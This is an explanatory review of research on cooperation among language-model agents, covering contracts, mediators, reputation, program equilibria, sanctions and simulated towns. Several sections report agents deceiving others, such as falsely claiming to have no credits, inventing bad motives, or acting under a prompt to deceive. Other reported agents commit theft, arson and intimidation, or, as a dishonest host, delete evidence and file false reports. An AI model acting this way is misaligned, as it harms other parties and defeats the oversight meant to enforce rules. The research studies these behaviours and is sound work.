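ANAC's organisers have changed what they reward. In 2011 they scored agents only on their own average utility. The main league in 2025 also counted how close agreements came to the Nash bargaining solution, which DeepMind's Diplomacy agents used to pick their deals. In the job example, that solution is the trade worth 0.8 to each side, so an agent scored this way has less reason to push for more at the other's expense. For 2026, Aydoğan and colleagues announced a league that would also reward agents for deceiving their opponents. Its results could show which kinds of deception work, but they would be poor evidence of how often agents deceive without a reward.

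## Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation compared

Binding agreements can also remove the temptation to defect in a social dilemma. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, compares them with three other rules that can do the same. Earlier studies had usually tried one such rule in one or two games, which made it hard to tell which rule worked best. *CoopEval* tested the same six language models under all four rules in four games.

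### Four changes to the prisoner's dilemma

Tewolde and colleagues call the four rules mechanisms. None of them removes a player's original options or adds points from outside the game. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma has smaller payoffs than Axelrod's. Two cooperators earn 2 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0.

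A contract is a binding agreement on payments between players that depend on what they do. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points. The payoffs become:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation strictly dominates. Any payment above 1 point has this effect, because defecting earned 1 extra point in the original game. If both cooperate, neither pays.

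A mediator is a third party that acts for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that all players can read beforehand. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows the row player's points.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
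| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating weakly dominates the other two options, meaning it never earns less than either and earns more than both when the other player also delegates. This depends on the mediator's plan. If the mediator always cooperated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a selfish player would defect.

Under repetition with the same partner, grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs if the chance of another round is at least one half. Under reputation, players change partners every round but see each new partner's past actions, so only strangers can retaliate. If they do, the incentive is the same as under repetition. With an 80 percent chance of another round, a defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each of the four further rounds it can expect to play.

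### A theorem that covers all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation among selfish players. If a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, each mechanism lets the players earn the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, even a point the players never expect to reach. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round.

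The proof uses the same idea each time. Players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and go back to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from it:

- With repetition, the plan is grim trigger.
- With reputation, players label one another good or bad. A player becomes bad by failing to cooperate when all its partners are good, and everyone defects against bad players. Punishing a bad player does not damage the punisher's own label.
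- With a mediator, players propose and approve only a plan that cooperates if everyone delegates and otherwise defects.
- With a contract, each cooperator collects a payment from every other player that is larger than any gain from defecting. The payments cancel out when everyone cooperates.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. A player who expects the others to refuse a contract gains nothing by signing it, since it takes effect only if everyone signs. Likewise, delegating to the mediator in the table earns no more than defecting if the other player defects.

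The proof for reputation also requires players to see their partners' full histories, including how earlier partners behaved. For shorter records, such as those in the experiment, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which cooperation may rest on threats that players would not want to carry out.

### How much cooperation the models achieved

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every combination of models played each game under each mechanism three times, except in the reputation games, where partners rotated. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels.

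In the repeated games, the prompt gave an 80 percent chance of another round and listed the results of the last three rounds. The researchers actually ran 15 rounds every time and gave later rounds less weight, so that a chance early ending could not distort the scores.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, the models played two less familiar games. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player earns that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Both players would earn 5 if they both named 5, but each can earn more by naming one less than the other, and repeating this reasoning leads both to name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether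 to share the returns.

The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 percent is the payoff from universal defection and 100 percent is the payoff from universal cooperation. The figures for individual games are calculated from the reported payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
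| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts did best on average, but their lead over mediators came mostly from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than either. A designer with a particular interaction in mind should therefore give more weight to results from the most similar game than to the average.

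The average also doesn't show how unevenly the players divided the gains. Under contracts, the two Gemini versions earned 106 and 114 percent of the cooperative payoff. Payments only move points between players, so anything above 100 percent came at the expense of other models. Claude averaged 56 percent, and in the public goods game it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, though that result varied a lot between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

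### Why selection helps under these rules

Tewolde and colleagues then applied replicator dynamics to the results. With no mechanism, the average payoff fell from 7 percent to 2 percent of the way to full cooperation. The average rose to 99 percent under repetition and to almost exactly 100 percent under mediators and contracts. They did not run the calculation for reputation, because scores from rotating partners can't be turned into a payoff table for pairs of models.

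The prisoner's dilemma shows why the same process can have opposite effects. Let *x* be the share of players who cooperate or, with a mediator, the share who delegate, and let everyone else defect. The mediator and contract are those worked out above.

| Rule | Average payoff of cooperators or delegators | Average payoff of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2*x* | 1 + 2*x* |
| Mediator | 1 + *x* | 1 |
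| Contract | 2 | 1 |

Selection increases whichever behaviour earns the most under the rules. Without a mechanism, defectors always earn 1 point more than cooperators, so cooperators die out. The contract gives cooperators that 1-point lead instead. With the mediator, delegators lead by *x*, so they grow from any starting share, but slowly while they are rare.

The 99 and 100 percent figures come from favourable conditions, though. The calculation largely removed the models that used the mechanisms badly, and nobody tried to write an agent to exploit loopholes in the contracts, as entrants in the supply chain contests did with the organisers' rules.

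### Why equally sound rules worked so differently

The mechanisms probably differ mainly in how much a player has to assume about the others. Under a good contract, a player can ignore what the others will do, because cooperating always gives it a higher payoff. When the game is repeated, a player has to expect its partner to return cooperation and punish defection. Reputation requires many strangers to interpret the same record in the same way.

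The models' written explanations fit this account. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, found doubts about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 percent of explanations under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons given were maximising the model's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, so the models mostly cooperated out of self-interest.

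Tewolde and colleagues also ran a control game, the stag hunt, in which two players do best by hunting together. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium because neither player gains by leaving, so each needs only some confidence that the other will join. Reputation came closest to the maximum payoff of 5 points, with averages of 4.96 and 4.89, and contracts came last of the four mechanisms with 4.33. The models could evidently use a partner's record when they weren't tempted to exploit that partner. GPT-4o and Qwen scored worst under contracts, possibly because the extra steps confused them.

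### Why a longer record did not help

More detailed records should help players tell punishment from exploitation. Suppose agent A defects against B because B has cheated others. Another agent, C, may punish A if it sees only that A defected, but if it also sees B's record, it can recognise that A was enforcing the norm.

But cooperation averaged 23 percent with the longer records, compared with 32 percent with the shorter ones. The models received the longer records as nested lists of who had played whom, which may have been hard to follow. The evidence that longer records reduced cooperation is weak, however. Nearly two thirds of the gap came from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the longer record did slightly better when Tewolde and colleagues showed two rounds of history instead of three, and also when they raised the chance of another round to 90 percent.

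A bigger problem was that a good record brought little benefit. Under the reputation mechanism, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. Every model except the Gemini versions also defected at least half the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Cooperation had little chance to recover from this start because the models punished bad records without rewarding good ones.

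When players saw only their partner's own record, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent. This effect was also in the wrong direction, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable to a selfish player. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing systems with explicit rules for which actions count as good, so that each agent would not have to work out a norm for itself.

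### How the models wrote contracts and mediators

The models voted on one another's contracts and mediators. A contract specified a payment for each action, and a mediator's plan specified one action for each possible number of delegators. Each model could approve as many proposals as it liked, so one good proposal was enough for the whole group if the others recognised it as good. For most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every player's approval in 70 to 90 percent of cases.

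The models were good at writing contracts for symmetric games. In the public goods game, 94 percent of their contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, as did 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with only 50 to 67 percent for the other models' contracts.

The size of the temptation may explain the difference. A partner who keeps the investor's money earns 20 points instead of 10, so a fine for defecting must be at least 10 points, compared with a little over 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The investor is tempted by a much smaller gain, so a model that based the fine on the investor's payoffs would set it too low.

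Mediators failed more often because of the players. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. But GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate even when it was in their interest. In some cases, GPT-4o recognised the best action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A plan that needs everyone to delegate fails if even one player does not. If each player independently delegates 80 percent of the time, two players both delegate in 64 percent of games, and all three players in a three-player game delegate in only 51 percent.

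### What the comparison leaves out

In these games, the software made every contract payment and carried out the mediator's plan exactly, and no mediator could be bribed or mistaken. Repetition needs no such enforcement, so its 59 percent may be more impressive than the 80 percent for contracts. Contracts also need something the players can transfer and value equally, which is easy with points but harder with things such as a late delivery or a damaged reputation.

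The games were small, with two or three players and at most four actions, and every player knew all the payoffs. In a real supply chain, the parties may disagree about whether somebody defected. The prompt also told the models to be selfish, so the results show how well they pursued that goal under each rule, and are weaker evidence about agents with other instructions. These mechanisms would support a price cartel as readily as a public good, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among the players can harm everyone else.

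### Programs that read each other

Letting each player read the other's program before the game can also support cooperation, because a player can then make its cooperation depend on what the other program will do. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither author could gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they earn 2 points each in the prisoner's dilemma above. Anyone who switches to another program faces defection and earns at most 1. However, CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically but differs from it by one character.

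Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that avoid this problem by searching for mathematical proofs. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each first needs a proof about the other. If a proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so its conclusion would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that in such a case the proof does exist.

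The same reasoning can also produce defection. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, although their rule sounds more trusting: each cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. A proof that both defect would cause both to defect, and by the same reasoning as before, this means they find such a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe more surprising results like this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). A designer therefore can't predict whether these programs will cooperate from how friendly their rules sound.

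A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two programs that simulated each other would never finish, so a program described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates outright with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an opponent that always defects earns 3*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 2*e*, on average, while one that always cooperates earns 2. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if *e* is at most one half. This is the same condition as for repetition, with 1 − *e* as the chance of another round, because each further simulation corresponds to a further round.

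Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results of every pairing among eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium. But when they applied replicator dynamics, every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation. In most cases, DupocBot survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and a third program, which cooperates with any program that cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. When they limited what programs could learn about each other, cooperation generally fell.

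These results depend on which programs the researchers included, although three other selections gave similar results. More seriously, searching through all possible proofs would take far too long in practice. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do rather than running them.

### Tournaments with visible source code

In practice, programs written to read each other's code have been less impressive. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-round prisoner's dilemma among 21 programs, each of which received its opponent's code and had ten seconds to decide. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, and the winner was biased towards defection.

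Luck had a lot to do with the result. Three functionally identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When a reader repeated the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third on average, behind two programs that almost always defected. Defection scored well because many entries did not reliably punish it. The cooperative equilibria in the theory depend on opponents that can recognise a defector, and few entrants managed to write a program that could.

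Quinn's program, which came first in the reruns, was designed to wait nine seconds before defecting against most opponents. The delay didn't raise its own score of 1, but an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld explains that prizes for rank encourage such behaviour. He proposes that the organiser split the entrants into two groups, have each program play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. Harming an opponent then can't improve a program's rank, but each program faces only about half as many opponents, so the scores are less reliable.

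Programs that looked ahead did better in a 2014 contest with 100-round matches. The leading programs simulated their opponents and cooperated with those that would punish defection. However, a variant of Tit for Tat that used no simulation had the second-highest average score in the first stage. Reading an opponent's code may add little once players have a history to respond to.

Language models could make visible code more useful, because they can read unfamiliar programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. But a player also needs to know whether a program would retaliate,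 and this test did not measure that, since Tit for Tat and an unconditional cooperator would both count as cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs for a series of ten matches. Before each new match, an agent could read its opponent's previous program, and the programs could read each other's current code while they ran. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

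The programs relied most on reading code in the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they then became simpler, many of them versions of Tit for Tat that responded only to past moves. The agents still responded to their opponents between matches. A judge model classified only about 10 percent of later programs as showing no response to the opponent's previous program.

Under replicator dynamics, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix, while in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. Visible code alone therefore did not ensure that honest agents would win. These contests also guaranteed that the code each player showed was the code that ran. Outside a tournament, players would need a way to check this, and an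 agent that asks a language model for each move has no short program that others could read to predict what it will do.

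## Punishing a breach or preventing it

Contracts and mediators were the two most successful rules in *CoopEval*. A contract deters a breach by penalizing the agent that commits it, which makes the breach unprofitable, while a mediator stops a breach before it takes effect.

Both relied on software for enforcement. Without it, somebody has to notice a breach and accept a loss to punish it, and the offender has to respond to the punishment.

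### What deterrence requires

Suppose five players each have 10 units and can put any number of them into a common pot, which doubles before the players share it equally. Each contributed unit returns 0.4 to its giver, so it costs a net 0.6. If an inspector detects a withheld unit with probability *q* and charges a fine *F* for it, contributing is the selfish choice when

*q* × *F* > 0.6.

If the inspector catches every withheld unit, any fine above 0.6 per unit is enough to deter withholding. If it catches one in four, the fine must exceed 2.4. If it catches one in 20, the fine must exceed 12, which is more than a player's starting stake. Harsher fines can therefore only partly make up for poor detection.

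Without an inspector, the players have to punish one another. Suppose a player can spend 1 unit to take 3 from another player. A player that keeps all 10 units gains 6, so a punisher has to spend slightly more than 2 to outweigh that gain. If the offender then contributes everything in the next round, every other player receives 4 more. The punisher ends up about 2 units better off, and the other three end up 4 better off without spending anything.

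A player that obeys the rule but leaves the burden of punishing to others is a second-order free rider. If everyone does this, nobody punishes. Punishing is also risky, because in this example the punisher loses on average if the fine is less than 50% likely to work.

### Language models that could punish one another

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would pay for enforcement. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward and punish each other. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in its group's pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away from it. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

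The table shows results for six of the nine models and settings, and for people in an earlier experiment. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
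| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| People | 92.9% in the final rounds | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |

The last three models in the table were trained to reason at length before answering. Two of them, o1-mini and o1-preview, often avoided the sanctioning group and contributed little, though the o1-preview figures come from a single run. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing was the best choice in a group where nobody could punish it. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group, so reasoning does not always lead a model to avoid sanctions.

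People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Favoring rewards may have saved the models a lot of tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. GPT-4o mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned 41.4 tokens a round, compared with GPT-4o's 48.1. It would have earned about 49 with the same contributions and no punishment, and 40 if no agent had contributed. Punishment therefore used up more than four fifths of what its agents gained by cooperating.

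The effect of punishment also varied between models in Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a donor game, in which each decides how much of its resources to give to others. The richer half survived each generation and passed their strategies on to new agents. Without punishment, cooperation evolved reliably among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. Letting agents spend resources to remove twice as much from another agent helped one model's population sustain cooperation but did not have the same effect on the others.

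### Fines, a court and a mediator in one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several kinds of enforcement in the same market. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed. Agents bartered with their neighbours and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own.

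Each version of the market ran for 200 rounds. After 50 rounds, Ng and Shen began adding programs that cheated in every trade, and 16 of the 34 traders were cheats by the last 50 rounds. The table shows the average points that honest agents collected.

| Rule | How it worked | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Completed a trade as agreed if both sides delegated | 359 | 1,556 |
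| Choice of partners | Agents could cut links to some traders and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines | Software warned, fined and then suspended offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents could only warn one another | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that broke a signed contract paid the victim 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone could see a score based on past trades | 283 | 1,105 |
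| Court | A complaint cost 1, and a guilty trader paid 5 | 206 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | An agent could spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Second-order free riding, Ng and Shen's explanation for the failure of paid punishment, doesn't fit the size of the loss. If all the agents had left punishment to others, nobody would have punished, and they would have earned about as much as agents with no rule. Instead, they earned 43 percent less, and they were already 41 percent behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. The agents may have wasted points punishing one another or traded less. Counting the punishments and trades would help to show which.

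The comparison also favoured prevention, because the cheats followed a fixed program that fines could not change. A fine only reduces such a program's funds, while a mediator can stop it from cheating and a suspension can keep it out of the market for a while.

Contracts had done best in *CoopEval*, but here they did worse than having no rule. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they completed less than a quarter as many trades as agents with no rule.

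Ng and Shen then replaced the fixed cheats with language-model agents and tried six versions of a prompt that told them to sabotage the market. The most effective version reduced honest agents' earnings under the mediator by 13 percent, but the first version raised them by 14 percent. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance, including the mediator's 15 percent lead over the second-placed rule. Its lead over paid punishment is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

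### Removals that did not deter

In Sakib, Haque and colleagues' *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language models chose memes to post on simulated forums and could change their behaviour in response to penalties. They earned points for popular posts. The simulation removed 30 percent of harmful memes, and agents lost points for each removal. In a tournament among the ten models, agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 percent of the time after a removal and 34.5 percent after a round without one.

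Removals did not necessarily make the agents worse. The models that posted harmful memes most often also tended to have more posts removed, so they make up a larger share of the rounds that follow a removal. Two Gemma models, for example, chose harmful memes about 90 percent of the time and had the highest removal rates. Comparing each model only with itself would avoid this problem.

A separate experiment by Sakib and colleagues provides better evidence. They raised the chance of removal from 30 to 50 percent and told the models about it. The share of harmful choices rose from 30 to 36 percent with a neutral prompt, and from 40 to 43 percent when agents had to earn enough points to survive. Both increases could be due to chance, but neither result shows the fall that deterrence should produce.

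Harmful memes were already a bad choice before this change. With a 30 percent chance of removal, the best harmful meme earned an average of about 2,850 points, compared with about 5,430 for the best humorous one. The models were told that harmful posts might be removed but not how many points the memes earned on average, and they seem to have assumed that provocative memes would earn more. A sanction can therefore make a breach unprofitable without deterring an agent that misjudges the payoffs.

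The threat of elimination did affect the agents' choices. When Sakib and colleagues added a rule that eliminated any agent that missed a points target, harmful choices rose from 30 to 39 percent. Raising the target without that threat had little effect.

### A town without enforcement

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could move around, work, write, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools. They could also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings. The prompt and the tool descriptions called these acts criminal, and agents could file complaints at a police station, but no punishment followed.

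The outcome depended heavily on the model. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived, committed no crimes, and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. The Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, although crimes made up 5.3 percent of their actions. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents had a crime rate of 4.6 percent and all died within four days. The GPT-5 mini agents committed few crimes but also died out, so a low crime rate was not enough for a society to survive. Most of the deaths appear to have resulted from agents running out of energy, not from violence.

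A fifth town mixed the four models, and three agents survived. The Grok agents' crime rate there was only 0.4 percent. Akkil and colleagues suggest that their more law-abiding neighbours influenced them, but the Grok agents also played only three of the ten roles, and the figures come from one run.

In the mixed town, one agent also tried to punish another privately. After Flora, a Gemini agent, burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only crimes in more than 4,000 actions, and they did not stop Flora from committing more arson.

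### Adding enforcement to the town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a smaller version of the town from its published prompts and logs to test the effect of enforcement. They ran it 79 times, for two or three simulated days each. They used only a newer Grok model because the original Grok town had been among the most violent.

In the prevention condition, software blocked every attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson. In the deterrence conditions, crimes went ahead, but victims and witnesses could report them, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. The deterrence conditions used two standards of proof. With ordinary witness reports, the software accepted a true report with a fixed probability for each crime, from 6.5 to 48.6 percent, based on police figures from New South Wales. With a signed record of every action, it could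 prove any report of a real crime.

The table gives totals for five runs of each condition. Runs lasted three days when agents had to go to the police station to report a crime, and two days when they could report from anywhere.

| Where agents could report | Enforcement | Crimes | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station | None | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Police station | Witness reports | 267 | 43 | 17 |
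| Police station | Signed record | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Police station | Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anywhere | Witness reports | 154 | 50 | 21 |
| Anywhere | Signed record | 118 | 39 | 36 |

When agents could report from anywhere, the software proved 92 percent of reports with the signed record and 42 percent without it. Crime was also lower with the record in four of the five pairs of runs. But agents with the record read in their prompts that a reported crime was always proven, while the others read only that it might be, so this statement alone could have caused the difference.

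One agent, Anchor, committed 86 percent of the crimes in these runs and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its role, which came from the original town, was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The typical offender committed another crime on its next turn after a penalty, one simulated hour later.

With the signed record, crimes by agents other than Anchor fell from 28 to 11. The totals imply that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, which accounts for more than half of the overall decrease. Hyland-Wood and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the record reduced crime only among the other agents. Each condition had only five short runs, and the runs differed widely, so either change could be due to chance.

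The penalties were also too weak to deter a selfish agent. Intimidation, the most common crime, earned an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, and the offender lost 210 points if a report was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 without it. To make intimidation unprofitable, agents would have had to report more than 38 percent of cases with the record, or 78 percent without it.

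Reporting creates its own free-rider problem, because the reporter risks retaliation while the whole town benefits if the penalty works. In the runs where agents could report from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

### When the enforcer cheats

Prevention depends on whoever controls the software. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, and the one that included Anchor ran the town's platform. When this host was honest, there were no crimes. They then programmed the host to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against the other organisations' agents.

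Over five runs, the dishonest host let through 71 crimes, all by Anchor, and rejected all 42 complaints about them. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents received penalties. The victims kept filing complaints, 3 on the first day and 24 on the second, but nobody proposed removing an agent that belonged to the host.

In the alternative system, each organisation kept a copy of the signed record and checked every action itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. The same attempts to cheat then produced no crimes and no false convictions.

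This result follows largely from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. The agents had no way to attack the record, and the dishonest organisation still enforced the rules fairly on everyone else's actions. Because each action needed every other organisation's approval, the dishonest one could have blocked its rivals' legitimate actions, but the study did not test this.

Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed its system of rules, so they had an interest in the outcome. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which reduces the concern but does not replace an independent test. The deterrence results are also hard to generalise because they come from a single model and one dominant offender.

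### Why sanctions worked in Diplomacy

In DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, agents that attacked deal-breakers made keeping almost every promise the best strategy. This result came from the researchers tuning their Learned Deviator over many games to win as often as possible, not from an offender learning from punishment during a game. By contrast, nobody adjusted Anchor after its penalties in the simulated town.

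Language-model agents may ignore sanctions because they don't learn from payoffs during a run. The town is a poor test of this explanation because intimidation was still profitable on average. *MemeEconomy* is a better test because the models kept choosing harmful memes that earned less, though they had to infer the payoffs from a limited number of posts. Models respond more reliably to consequences stated in the prompt. Contracts with known payments greatly increased cooperation in *CoopEval*, and the Cournot firms that were notified of penalties every round colluded less.

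Forgetting is a less likely explanation for Anchor's behaviour, because Anchor mentioned the reports against it in its written reasoning. It treated them there as further conflict rather than as a penalty.

Anchor's prompt is a more likely explanation. All ten agents ran on the same model and faced the same penalties, but only Anchor, which was instructed to create conflict, committed crimes constantly. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed the benefits of Influence, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three, so the reward was probably not the main motive. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the same role in the original town for 15 days without committing a crime. Anchor's behaviour therefore seems to come from both its role and a model that would act it out violently.

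Researchers could test this by giving Anchor's role to other agents and varying the penalty from well below the gain from a crime to well above it. If an agent in that role kept offending when the penalty for every crime clearly exceeded the gain, and stopped when its role changed, the prompt would be overriding the penalty.

Agents that respond to penalties may still not sustain deterrence by themselves, because an agent that weighs its payoffs carefully enough to be deterred by a fine also has reason to leave punishing to others. DeepMind's researchers avoided this problem by programming agents to punish. Other designers could pay agents for accurate reports of breaches or have software impose the sanctions.

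### What prevention cannot cover

Prevention works regardless of what an agent wants or remembers, but someone has to specify the forbidden act in advance. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' software blocked four of the town's 39 tools. Agents could still use the other 35 to insult or mislead one another, or to plan together against a third agent.

The original Claude town shows how much a list of crimes can miss. It had no violence, theft or arson, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which agents pleaded for credits and claimed to have none when they still had some. A designer could have the software attach an agent's true balance to every request, but only after someone had noticed this trick.

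Some deception is harder to write a rule against. In Ng and Shen's market, the most effective saboteurs mentioned trades that had happened and invented bad motives for them. Other agents could check the trades in the public record, but not the motives. In the first 50 rounds of this attack, honest agents made over a quarter fewer trades with each other than in the same rounds when the cheats followed a fixed program.

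Blocking one act can also push agents towards another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tried a version of the town that allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching.

A broad ban avoids some of these gaps but may block useful actions. In the supply chain game, a ban on large first-day orders would have stopped the race to order early, but it would also have stopped a manufacturer with good reason to expect high demand. Prevention therefore works best for acts that are easy to define and almost never legitimate, such as taking goods without delivering the agreed payment. For misleading claims and vague promises, somebody usually has to judge the act afterwards, and a sanction will deter later ones only if agents expect it and care about it.

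## From the contest to unfamiliar partners and open settings

Most of the agents described so far knew the rules, their own payoffs and roughly what kind of opponent to expect. Outside a contest, an agent may have to work out who its partners are, what its user wants and whether anybody else needs the same resources. Several experiments that put agents in such situations provide the most direct evidence of how far behaviour in contests carries over.

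### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested language models with partners they had never met, as Melting Pot had done with trained agents. The models described in ordinary English what they wanted to do, and a program called the game master decided what happened.

Smith and colleagues built the scenarios from five environments.

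| Environment | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Reality show | Play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk before each |
| Pub coordination | Choose a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when some pubs may be closed |
| Haggling | Negotiate prices as merchants over several rounds |
| Labour action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep working |
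| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders, and contribute to it |

The labour environment is a social dilemma. A strike raises wages for everyone if enough workers join, but each worker would rather keep earning while the others strike. Suppose there are ten workers. In a resident scenario, eight might run an entrant's program while two run a background program that never strikes. This tests whether the entrant's agents can keep a strike going despite the other two. In a visitor scenario, one worker might run the entrant's program while the other nine run background programs. If those nine strike only when the union organiser calls for it, the entrant's agent has to notice this convention and follow it.

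No fixed rule does well in every scenario. A visitor that always strikes helps a group of strikers, but it just loses pay if its colleagues never strike.

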